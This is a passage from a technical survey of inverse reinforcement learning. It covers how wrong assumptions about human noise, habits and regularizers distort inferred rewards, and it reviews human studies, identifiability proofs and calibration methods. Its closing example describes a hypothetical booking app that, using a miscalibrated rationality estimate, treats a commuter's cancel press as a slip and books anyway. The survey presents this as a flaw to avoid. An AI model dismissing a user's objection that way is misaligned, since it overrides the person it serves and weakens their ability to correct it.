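The strong preference for X appears in both columns, although it could be about 30 percent larger or smaller. The weak preference can reverse if the person might have a habit, but not if only the shape of the distribution is uncertain. This agrees with the derivations, in which a wrong reference policy could reverse the preference inferred from a choice between two options, but a wrong regularizer could not.

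The answer also depends on how far we let the distribution depart from the usual one. With no limit, a 73 percent share is compatible with every positive preference, even if we rule out habits. Christensen and Connault show that as the allowed distance grows, their bounds approach the full range of counterfactuals possible with no assumption about the distribution, if the starting distribution is broad enough. They recommend examining large deviations as well as tiny ones. In their dynamic choice example, the counterfactual could move much more easily in one direction than the other, which an analysis of tiny deviations can miss.

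In *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, Ertian Chen (2025) applied a similar method to new car sales in the United Kingdom, Germany and France. Chen varied the assumptions about how unobserved influences on buyers evolve over time, which is a different mistake from choosing the wrong shape for the shocks in one period. The estimated price elasticities, which measure how strongly demand responds to prices, changed by at most 15 percent, but the estimated benefit to consumers of an extra $3,000 subsidy for electric cars changed by up to 103 percent. Sales data contain a lot of information about how buyers respond to small price changes, but the benefit of a subsidy depends on how much buyers value the cars, which the model must infer, as an IRL learner infers a reward.

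## Studies with human demonstrators

Few studies with human demonstrators directly test how a wrong behavior model affects the inferred rewards, and those few are small. Ghosal and colleagues added a study with seven participants to their simulations, and Hong and colleagues added one with ten. Psychologists have much more data on how people depart from maximizing reward, but they rarely use it to infer rewards. Their data can help identify which wrong assumptions a learner is likely to make about people, but not how much those assumptions change the inferred rewards.

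### Seven people and slippery controls

Human participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study used the same kind of colored grid as the simulated participants. The screen showed how much each color was worth, and reaching the goal within 25 steps earned a bonus of 250. Each participant gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons for each of five reward functions.

The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The marker moved six times a second and kept going in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. When comparing paths, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each path were on each color.

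One learner assumed $\hat\beta = 1$. The other estimated $\hat\beta$ from the same person's feedback on four of the rewards and then inferred the fifth, which gave 35 tests. The fitted learner did better with demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so $\hat\beta = 1$ probably underestimated their rationality. Underestimating it did little harm in the simulations either.

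These results point to a wrong strength, specifically one that differs between types of feedback. But the researchers built that difference into the controls, so the study doesn't show how large it usually is. The p-values may also overstate the evidence, because five tests on the same person are not independent. With seven people, the lowest p-value a two-sided sign test could give is about 0.016, and only if the fitted learner had done better for all of them or worse for all of them.

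The sliding marker also creates a default action, which no value of $\hat\beta$ can represent. Suppose a participant wants to turn but presses the key in time on only 40 percent of occasions. The marker goes straight on the other 60 percent, and a learner that leaves the sliding out of its model infers that the participant prefers the tiles straight ahead. The learner's reference policy is wrong, and fitting $\hat\beta$ changes only the size of the inferred preference, so a learner with a corrected $\hat\beta$ may still infer the wrong preference.

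### Ten pilots and one straight path

Hong and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The only unknown part of the reward was the pad's horizontal position. Ten people from the Berkeley AI research community played a version with simplified controls. The researchers pooled the players' flights and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off center.

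This cloned policy served as the true demonstrator. The learner's model acted like the clone with probability $w$ and like a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As $w$ rose from 0 to 1, the KL divergence between the clone and the model fell, and so did the error in the inferred position. A second experiment kept the learner's model near-optimal and moved the demonstrator toward the clone, and the result was similar.

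Part of this outcome was guaranteed. The divergence is convex in $w$ and equals zero at $w = 1$, so it can't rise as $w$ approaches 1. The learner's model is also exactly right at $w = 1$, so any error remaining there must come from limited data or ambiguity. The experiment was needed to show that the error didn't jump at intermediate values of $w$. That result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one of the many ways a model of a person can be slightly wrong.

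Suppose a person prefers X to Y by 0.2 and chooses X 55 percent of the time, as a softmax with $\alpha = 1$ predicts. The three models below all predict 60 percent for this preference, so each has the same KL divergence from the person's behavior, about 0.005.

| Assumed model | Prediction for the true preference | Preference inferred from 55% |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat\beta = 2$, no habit | 60% | 0.1 |
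| $\hat\beta = 1$, chooses X by default 55% of the time | 60% | 0 |
| $\hat\beta = 0.5$, chooses X by default 57% of the time | 60% | −0.2 |

The first model leads to an inferred preference in the right direction, the second to indifference, and the third to a reversed preference. A path that moves steadily from one starting model toward the person passes through only one model at each level of divergence, so it might pass through the first model and never come near the third.

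The worst case is the largest error among all models at a given divergence, so finding it requires searching all of them. Mixing a good pilot with an average human pilot will not produce the narrow spike of probability in Hong and colleagues' negative theorem unless one of the two already has it.

Cloning a single policy from ten people turns the differences between them into randomness within that policy, so the experiment can't show what happens when a learner applies one model to people who differ. The players' main error was misjudging gravity, which is a false belief about the environment, not a wrong regularizer, regularization strength or reference policy.

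### Choice noise changes with the task and the person

If each person had a fixed strength $\alpha$, a learner could measure it once and reuse it. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who completed three learning tasks in one session. In the first, they learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred. In the second, they looked for coins in two boxes, and the better box switched sides without warning.

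The average fitted $\alpha$ was 0.095 for the butterflies and 0.33 for the boxes, and it varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. If one option is better by 0.2, a softmax with these values chooses it 89 percent of the time in the first task and 65 percent in the second. A learner that used the butterfly $\hat\alpha$ for the boxes would infer preferences that were 3.5 times too weak.

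The extra noise in the second task may have had a purpose, since someone who never tries the other box is slow to notice a switch. Eckstein and colleagues note that the fitted values matched what each task required. A behavior model that treats every departure from the best-looking option as error would not account for such a purpose.

A person's noise in one task is also a poor predictor of their noise in another. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave five tasks to 548 people online. Among the parameters that act as an inverse temperature, the strongest correlation between two tasks was 0.23, or about 0.35 when they estimated both tasks jointly to allow for measurement error. Yet when 115 people repeated the tasks two weeks later, most parameters were at least fairly stable. So noise seems to be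 more a lasting feature of how a person does a particular task than a general trait. Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\hat\beta$ and tested it in the same task with the same controls, which is the easiest case.

*Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (2024) found a stronger correlation between two tasks, 0.47, in how closely choices followed positive feedback, but no significant correlation for negative feedback. That paper and Eckstein and colleagues both find that noise falls as adolescents become adults. A learner that assumes everyone's choices are equally noisy would therefore tend to give teenagers' preferences too little weight when adding them to adults' preferences.

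Economists who measure attitudes to risk can also mistake random errors for preferences. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis, concludes that people with lower cognitive abilities make more errors but don't differ in their taste for risk. It also explains how a test can confuse the two. Suppose a test offers a choice between a gamble worth 50 euros on average and each of a series of safe amounts from 10 to 70 euros. Someone who chooses at random takes the safe amount half the time, as if the gamble were worth about 40 euros to them, and so appears to dislike risk. If the safe amounts run from 30 to 90 euros, the same person appears to like it. The mistake is assuming the wrong temperature, but because the amounts in euros fix the scale of the rewards, it leads to inferring a preference the person doesn't have.

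### Noise also changes within a task

Other experiments suggest that $\beta$ varies by situation. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) fitted $\beta$ separately for conditions with different kinds of uncertainty. The fitted value was lower when wins or losses were noisier but did not depend on how quickly the underlying odds changed.

Having something else to remember has a similar effect. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* (2023), 49 people learned when to press a button and when to hold back, with and without a memory task at the same time. Under memory load, their choices depended less on the difference in value, even when that difference was large. A learner with a single $\hat\alpha$ would infer that people care less about the same outcome when they have something else to remember. This kind of error can change the best plan, as in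 the example of the distracted commuter at the interchange.

A softmax with a constant $\alpha$ predicts more errors when two options are close in value, so more errors in hard choices are not by themselves evidence that $\alpha$ varies. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (2019) found that choices were more inconsistent when they were harder, but difficulty explained only 1.4 percent of the variation in inconsistency from one trial to the next. Some of the remaining variation is surely measurement error, since a single choice provides little information, but much of it could come from attention, fatigue and other influences that change within a session.

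People's errors may also not follow a softmax. The review *Noise in Cognition* (2025) distinguishes noise in the estimates people compare from lapses, in which people give a response they didn't intend. Noisy estimates mostly cause errors when options are close, while lapses can happen however clear the choice is. Eckstein and colleagues' best model of their third task also used a single noise rate instead of a temperature.

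Even rare lapses distort estimates of strong preferences, as with the earlier agent who picked at random once in a thousand choices. If a person with $\alpha = 1$ picks at random 4 percent of the time, a softmax learner that knows $\alpha$ infers 0.95 for a true preference of 1, but only 3.6 for a true preference of 5.

### Habits as a reference policy

The best psychological evidence for a reference policy comes from work on policy compression. The idea is that remembering what to do in each situation takes mental effort, so people simplify by favoring actions they take often. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure the complexity of a policy by the mutual information $I(S;A)$ between states and actions, which is how much knowing the state tells us about the action. It is zero for someone who acts the same way in every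 state. The policy that earns the most reward for a given complexity is

$$\pi(a|s) \propto P(a)\,\exp\big(\beta Q(s,a)\big), \qquad P(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,\pi(a|s).$$

This is the softmax with a reference policy, except that the person's own overall frequency of each action, $P(a)$, takes the place of a fixed $\mu$. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) gives the exact connection:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\mu)\big] = I(S;A) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\mu).$$

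The left side is the usual penalty for departing from a habit. If the habit gradually adapts to the person's average behavior, the last term disappears, leaving only the complexity.

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Each of the three tasks compared two conditions. The last column gives the effect size in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

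| What changed | Bias toward the frequent key | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| One picture appeared three times as often as each of the others | People preferred its key to an equally poor one when they saw another picture | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key always paid for all three pictures | People preferred it to another key that also always paid | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| The time limit fell from 2 seconds to 1 | People pressed the frequent key more often for a picture where it was not the best | 0.32 |

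The second task tests the reference policy most directly. Both keys earned the same reward with certainty, yet people favored the one they used more often. A learner that assumes no habit would wrongly infer that this key was more rewarding. Standard reinforcement learning models, including one with a separate working memory, did not predict this bias. In the third task, the time limit increased the bias and made choices more random, as expected if time pressure raises $\alpha$, which gives habit more influence relative to reward.

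The first task shows that such a habit depends on the environment. In a simplified version, the right key gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and $\beta = 3$. If one picture appears on 60 percent of trials and the other two on 20 percent each, the formula implies that the person presses the common picture's key 64 percent of the time overall and each of the others 18 percent. When the person sees one of the rarer pictures, they press the common picture's key 14 percent of the time and the other wrong key only 4 percent. A learner that knows $\beta$ but assumes no habit infers that the common picture's key is better than the other wrong key by 0.43, although both give a reward of 0. This false preference disappears if all three pictures appear equally often, so a learner can't simply measure such a habit in one environment and subtract it in another.

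The evidence for a bias is stronger than the evidence that people trade reward against complexity optimally. In the second task, always pressing the shared key would have earned every reward at zero complexity. Someone who knew this and wanted only reward and simplicity would never have pressed anything else, but people's preference for that key was much weaker. Most participants across the tasks also earned less than the optimal policy of the same complexity would have, and Lai and Gershman suggest that motor habits or a tendency to repeat the previous action could contribute. The bias might also come partly from sensible guessing, since someone who can't remember which key to press for a picture does well to try the one that is usually right. Whatever causes the bias, the consequence is the same for a learner that assumes a uniform reference policy.

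Lai and Gershman also reanalyzed an earlier experiment with 40 people and found the bias at every number of pictures tested. The bias grew slightly, though not steadily, as people had more pictures to remember. A heavier memory load may therefore increase the influence of habit as well as noise. Piray and Daw use a default policy to explain other biases, such as the Stroop effect, in which people struggle to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color.

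The maze study by Lancia and colleagues gives mixed support to the idea of a fixed cost for leaving a habit. One group could take any route to each landmark, while another was told to take shortcuts. People in the first group departed further from the trained route when the shortest path saved more steps, as a trade-off between reward and control cost predicts. Participants also stopped to look around more often at places where the correct turn depended on the destination. But most people varied widely from trial to trial in how far they departed from the trained route, so a single $\hat\alpha$ would not describe one of them well. It would not describe all the participants well either, because a few in the first group followed the trained route almost every time.

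The shortcut group departed further from the trained route than the first group did. The instruction may have lowered their cost of control, or they may have wanted something different because the researchers had asked them for a shortcut.

### Rewards that the experimenter assigned

These measurements of noise all depend on knowing what the participants wanted. Experimenters usually tell people what earns points and assume that they want the points. But as *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* (2017) points out, softmax choices reveal only the ratio of value to temperature. Eckstein and colleagues' participants may therefore have been noisier with the boxes or just less interested in them.

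People may also want things that the experimenter left out. Lancia and colleagues suggest that some of their participants took shorter routes to save time or physical effort. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that people sometimes seek complex behavior because it gives them more control, which would make complexity a benefit rather than the penalty it is assumed to be.

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration method requires getting a person to adopt a known reward. Their participants had little reason to do so, because each received 15 dollars regardless of score or session length. Someone who wanted to leave early might have headed straight for the goal every time and ignored the colors. This consistent preference for short paths would look like noise under the assigned reward, and the fitted $\hat\beta$ would be too low for learning what that person wanted.

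## Whether the behavior process can be estimated from the data

A learner that doesn't trust its assumptions about $\alpha$ and $\mu$ might try to estimate them from the same behavior that it uses to infer the reward. The obstacle is visible in the objective itself. Relative entropy to $\mu$ is Shannon's term plus a term in $\log\mu$, so a person with reward $r$ and reference policy $\mu$ maximizes the same thing as a person with no habits and the reward

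$$r(s,a)+\alpha\log\mu(a|s).$$

At best, behavior reveals this sum, but not how it divides into what the person wants and what the person does by default.

### Every reward fits some habit

In an earlier example, a person's reward for X was 1 higher than for Y, but they took Y 77 percent of the time out of habit. With $\alpha = 1$, each row below fits that behavior exactly.

| Assumed default probability of Y | Inferred preference |
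|---|---|
| 50% | Y by 1.2 |
| 77% | none |
| 90% (the truth) | X by 1 |
| 99% | X by 3.4 |

The same freedom exists in longer tasks. Take any reward and solve the formula for the optimal policy, as Chen and colleagues state it, for the reference policy instead:

$$\mu(a|s)=\pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\big((V(s)-Q(s,a))/\alpha\big).$$

The reference policy's probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which requires $V(s)=-\alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)\exp(-Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has exactly one solution for any bounded reward. So for any such reward, including the exact opposite of the true one, there is a reference policy that explains the behavior perfectly.

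At one extreme, the reward is zero and $\mu = \pi$, so the person wants nothing and acts from habit alone. At the other, $\mu$ is uniform and the reward is $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$, so the person prefers the actions they take most often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the Shannon model is right, $\log\pi$ gives the same differences in value between policies as the true reward does, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Both explanations fit the behavior perfectly, so the fit can't show whether $\log\pi$ contains everything a planner needs to know about the person's wants or only records their habits.

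Economists have a parallel result for games. In a quantal response equilibrium, random shocks to payoffs make each player's response to the others noisy. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in 2008 that this model can fit any behavior in any finite game if the shocks may follow any distribution. In that case, a good fit is not evidence for the model or for the payoffs assumed in it.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

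*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) addresses the most general form of the problem. It defines a planner as any function from rewards to policies. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, noise, habit and bias, and the learner looks for a planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its reward and always outputs that policy.

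Three pairs always fit and are plainly absurd:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that greedily takes the best immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that greedily takes the worst immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Preferring the simplest pair gives little reason to reject the absurd ones. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A list of what a commuter does at every station under every timetable would be very long, but a short program can generate it by computing what a distracted commuter who wants to arrive early would do. Storing the result as a habit makes the program only a few instructions longer than the sensible explanation, "wants to arrive early but gets distracted". Armstrong and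 Mindermann use this construction to prove that the complexity of the absurd pairs is always within a small constant of that of the simplest pair. The proof assumes a programming language in which the extra instructions are short, because a contrived language could encode any pair as a single letter.

A small constant can still matter because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability. An explanation that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest description of the behavior, a simplicity prior could pick it out.

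Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair of behavior process and reward isn't the shortest pair that fits the behavior, but this part of their argument is a conjecture with qualitative support. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for things. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that only reproduces the behavior has to get the prices right, but a sensible pair must also specify how much of each price is bias and how much is a taste for chocolate, which takes additional information. These judgments differ across cultures, and some people change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

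I find the argument from negation harder to answer. If a planner and a reward fit the behavior, so do their negatives, which describe a person who wants the opposite and systematically acts against those wants. The two descriptions differ by little more than a pair of minus signs, so the choice of programming language could decide which is shorter.

Watching the person in more tasks may not help, because an absurd pair of behavior process and reward can fit the behavior in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that, without further assumptions, any policy an assistant follows will have at least half the worst possible regret under some possible reward.

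They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", claims about what counts as roughly rational that it cannot get from observation. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is making a mistake. Every model in the regularized family includes at least one. Requiring $\alpha$ to be positive rules out people who pursue the opposite of what they want, and fixing $\mu$ as uniform rules out people who act from habit alone. Hardly anyone would dispute the first assumption, but the second is often false. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions and enough data can settle the rest. They describe one attempt as promising, in which a flexible planner starts at noisy rationality and then adapts to a systematically irrational agent.

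### Calibrating on rewards the learner already knows

If the learner knows the reward during a test phase, it can estimate the rest of the behavior process from the person's responses. Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ this way from only five responses to each of four randomly chosen rewards. The learner picks the $\hat\beta$ that makes the responses most likely. For comparisons, this is the value at which the person's expected total reward under the model equals the total reward of their actual choices. This was enough in simulations where noise was the only source of error in people's responses.

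Twenty responses aren't always enough to estimate $\beta$ well. If each is a comparison between options that differ by 1 and the true $\beta$ is 1, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.5. If the true $\beta$ is 3, the person has a 38 percent chance of choosing the better option all 20 times, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\beta$ infinite. Since overestimating $\beta$ was the more harmful mistake in those simulations, a learner should use a prior or an upper limit. Each demonstration contains many choices, so demonstrations allow a more precise estimate.

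Ghosal and colleagues also suggest fitting $\hat\beta$ without a known reward, by averaging over all the rewards the person might have. This works only to the extent that the prior fixes how large the rewards are, as it did in their gridworld, where rewards had a fixed length. Without such a constraint, consistent behavior could reflect either a high $\beta$ or large rewards.

Calibrating $\beta$ alone can make the inferred rewards less accurate when a person has a habit. The person in the table above has $\alpha = 1$ and a 90 percent default for Y. Suppose X is better by 2 in half of the test questions and Y is better by 2 in the other half. The person takes X 45 percent of the time in the first half and 1.5 percent of the time in the second, so they choose the better option in 72 percent of the questions. A learner that assumes no habit attributes all the errors to noise and fits $\hat\beta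 = 0.47$. It then observes the original choice, where X is better by 1 but the person takes Y 77 percent of the time. With $\hat\beta = 1$, the learner would have inferred that Y was better by 1.2, but with the calibrated value it infers that Y is better by 2.6.

The same test data are enough to estimate both the reference policy and $\alpha$. The log-odds of choosing Y are 0.20 when X pays more and 4.20 when Y pays more. Their average, 2.20, is the log-odds of Y under the reference policy, which corresponds to odds of nine to one. Half their difference is $2/\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is 1. A learner that fits both parameters infers, correctly, that X is better by 1. It needs at least two known rewards, because with only one, every value of $\alpha$ has a reference policy that fits the data.

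The estimates are useful only if $\alpha$ and $\mu$ stay the same after the test. The human studies cast doubt on this, since fitted noise differed more than threefold between two tasks in one session, and people's default actions depended on how often each situation arose. Calibration is therefore most credible when the test closely resembles the real task, with the same controls, time pressure and mix of situations. Ghosal and colleagues mention a driving simulator as one place where it has worked well. Calibration is least credible for values that an experimenter cannot temporarily assign to a person.

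### One person in several tasks

A learner that can't assign a reward may still be able to watch the same person pursue the same unknown reward in different environments. This resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping. In the original commute, behavior doesn't change if the reward adds 4.5 for boarding the train to the interchange and subtracts 5 from every action there. Suppose that on some days half of those trains skip the interchange. The bonus for boarding is still 4.5, but the expected discounted loss is only 2.25, so a commuter with the shaped reward would board more often than one with the original reward. The learner can therefore tell the two rewards apart by watching the commuter on both kinds of day.

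According to Villin and colleagues, two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough. Their method chooses which dynamics to observe by first cycling through all available environments to get a rough estimate, then requesting demonstrations where they would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

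These results assume a known temperature and plain entropy, and observing behavior under new dynamics does not remove the need for either assumption. Doubling both the reward and $\alpha$ leaves behavior the same in every environment. A fixed habit $\mu$ cannot be detected either, because the person acts as if the reward were $r + \alpha\log\mu$ whatever the transition probabilities are. A learner that assumes no habit may find a single reward that predicts the person perfectly in every environment, even though part of that reward may be habit.

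To separate habit from reward, the learner must know something about what each can depend on. Suppose a fast train and a slow train leave from the left and right platforms, and on some days they swap platforms. The learner assumes that the person's reward depends only on the train and that the habit depends only on the platform.

| | Fast train on the left | Fast train on the right |
|---|---|---|
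| Share of trips from the left platform | 89% | 52% |
| Log-odds of the left platform | 2.10 | 0.10 |

The average of the two log-odds is 1.10, which measures the habit of choosing the left platform and corresponds to a default probability of 75 percent. Half their difference is 1, which measures the preference for the fast train in units of $\alpha$. The learner has recovered the habit and the direction of the preference without knowing the reward.

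The learner has not learned whether the pull of the left platform is really a habit. The person might enjoy waiting there because it is in the shade, which would produce the same percentages. Only the assumption that people don't care about platforms rules this out. The learner has not learned $\alpha$ either, because that requires a change in reward of known size, such as a price. If a one-euro surcharge on the fast train lowers the share in the first column from 89 to 83 percent, the log-odds have fallen by 0.5, so $\alpha$ is 2 euros and the fast train is worth 2 euros more to this person. Even with prices, the learner can't tell whether the pull is a habit or a liking, only that a liking would be worth 2.20 euros.

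The method also fails if the habit adapts. Suppose the trains swap only twice a year, and after each swap the person gradually forms a habit of choosing the platform with the fast train, again with a default of 75 percent. The log-odds of choosing the left platform are then 2.10 when the fast train is on the left and −2.10 when it is on the right. The learner concludes that there is no habit and that the preference is 2.1 times $\alpha$, more than double its true value.

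Of the three assumptions, the regularizer is the easiest to refute from behavior. Data from several tasks can reveal a wrong one because the shape of the noise affects how choices respond to a change in the stakes. For example, the learner that wrongly assumed Gumbel shocks had seen the commuter's choices at surcharges of 0 and 0.60 euros. At 0.30 euros, its prediction is off by only 1.4 percentage points, so detecting the error would take about 3,000 choices. At 1.60 euros, it is off by 18 points, and about 30 choices would be enough. A learner that can vary the stakes should therefore vary them widely.

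Better statistical methods do not make up for missing assumptions. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns a reward from experts in one environment and uses it to plan in another. It sets the experts' temperature to 1, which loses nothing as long as everything else is measured in the same units. It also assumes that the reference policies are known, which is a restriction. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, estimating the reward and the new plan jointly instead of one after the other reduced one measure of error in the estimated values from 83.4 to 6.7. This improvement is in sampling error, because both methods converge to the same answer with unlimited data, and that answer is wrong if the assumed temperature or reference policy is wrong.

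The paper leaves a misspecified temperature to future work and suggests three approaches: learning the temperature together with the reward, calibrating it with a validation criterion, or designing methods that remain stable when it is wrong. The first approach would need a way to set the scale of the reward. The second would too if the criterion were how well the model predicts held-out choices, because the model predicts them equally well at any temperature once the reward is rescaled to match.

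### Several people with declared levels of skill

Kim and colleagues use no behavior model. For each demonstrator, the learner receives only an upper limit on how far that person falls short of optimal under the true reward. It then keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of remaining rewards can shrink but not grow.

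Their counterexample to maximum entropy shows the difference. Suppose X is better than Y, and the learner considers gaps of up to 1 in either direction. One good demonstrator chooses X 95 percent of the time and has a limit of 0.05. Ten bad ones always choose Y and have a limit of 1. (The numbers are ours.) Y makes up 91 percent of the choices, so a maximum-entropy learner with $\hat\beta = 1$ for everyone infers that Y is better by 1, the largest gap it considers. Lowering $\hat\beta$ for the bad demonstrators helps, but at any positive value, enough of them will still lead the learner to infer that Y is better. If the learner uses the limits instead, the ten bad demonstrators don't rule out any gap in the range. If Y were better by $g$, the good demonstrator would fall short by $0.95g$, so its limit of 0.05 means $g$ can be at most 0.053.

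That is close to the truth by Kim and colleagues' measure, which is how suboptimal the truly optimal policy is under the worst remaining reward. But the set still contains rewards that slightly favor Y, and it always contains a reward under which all choices are equally good. The method picks the reward that maximizes the gap between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that is supposed to be much worse. When no natural baseline is available, Kim and colleagues suggest using a policy that chooses at random. In this example, random choice beats the average demonstrator, so the method would pick the reward that favors Y by 0.053, and an app that optimized it would always choose Y. The result therefore depends on the baseline as well as the limits.

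The experiments avoid this problem, and the results are good. In a 400-cell grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator planned perfectly except that it ignored any portals it didn't know how to use. The table shows how suboptimal the best policy was under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
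| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first two rows, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal, so it is optimal. In the last two rows, no demonstrator comes close to knowing the best policy, but the limits let the learner combine what each of them does well.

A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made wrong calls to the others. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one in 64 percent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

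The grid comparison is somewhat unfair to maximum entropy. Kim and colleagues set $\hat\beta$ to 1 for all demonstrators, and rewards had to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over 2,000 state-action pairs, so the learner couldn't rescale the reward to compensate for a wrong temperature. Fitting $\hat\beta$ might have narrowed the gap but probably wouldn't have closed it, because $\hat\beta$ models noise, not a demonstrator's ignorance of a portal.

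A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes nothing. The habitual person who takes Y 77 percent of the time when X is better by 1 falls short of the best choice by 0.77 on average. A limit of 0.77 is compatible with every possible gap between X and Y, while a limit of 0.1 rules out the true one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires an independent measure of good performance, which may exist for a skill with test scores, such as flying or arithmetic. For someone's values, measuring how far they fall short requires knowing the reward we are trying to infer.

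### Assuming too little rationality

When none of this is possible, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring toward a low $\hat\beta$. Their simulations support this advice for people with noisy behavior and small amounts of data, but it has drawbacks.

One effect of underestimating $\beta$ is slower learning. Suppose a person with $\beta = 1$ prefers either X or Y by a reward difference of 1, and a learner with estimate $\hat\beta$ has to infer which. Each choice of X multiplies the odds in favor of X by $e^{\hat\beta}$, and each choice of Y divides them by the same factor. To reach 95 percent confidence that the person prefers X, a learner with the correct $\hat\beta$ needs X to lead by 3 choices, which takes about 7 choices on average. With $\hat\beta = 0.1$, it needs a lead of 30, which takes about 65. A learner that selects its own queries may also select less informative ones, such as comparisons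 when an expert's demonstrations would be more informative.

With plenty of data and no restriction on the size of the reward, a learner that sets $\hat\beta$ to half the true value infers, with high confidence, preferences twice as strong as the real ones. An app would then value the commuter's connection at 1.80 euros more than the direct train, when the commuter values it at only 0.90 euros more, and would pay a surcharge of 1.50 euros for it.

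A low $\hat\beta$ exaggerates any habit mistaken for a preference just as much, and it makes a system less responsive to objections. Suppose an app assigns a 95 percent probability to a commuter preferring the connection by 1, and 5 percent to the commuter preferring the direct train by 1. It is about to book the connection when the commuter presses cancel. If people choose between buttons with $\beta = 3$, the probability that the commuter wants the connection should fall to 49 percent, and the app should book the direct train. An app that assumes $\hat\beta = 0.5$ still puts that probability at 92 percent, so it treats the objection as a slip and books the connection.
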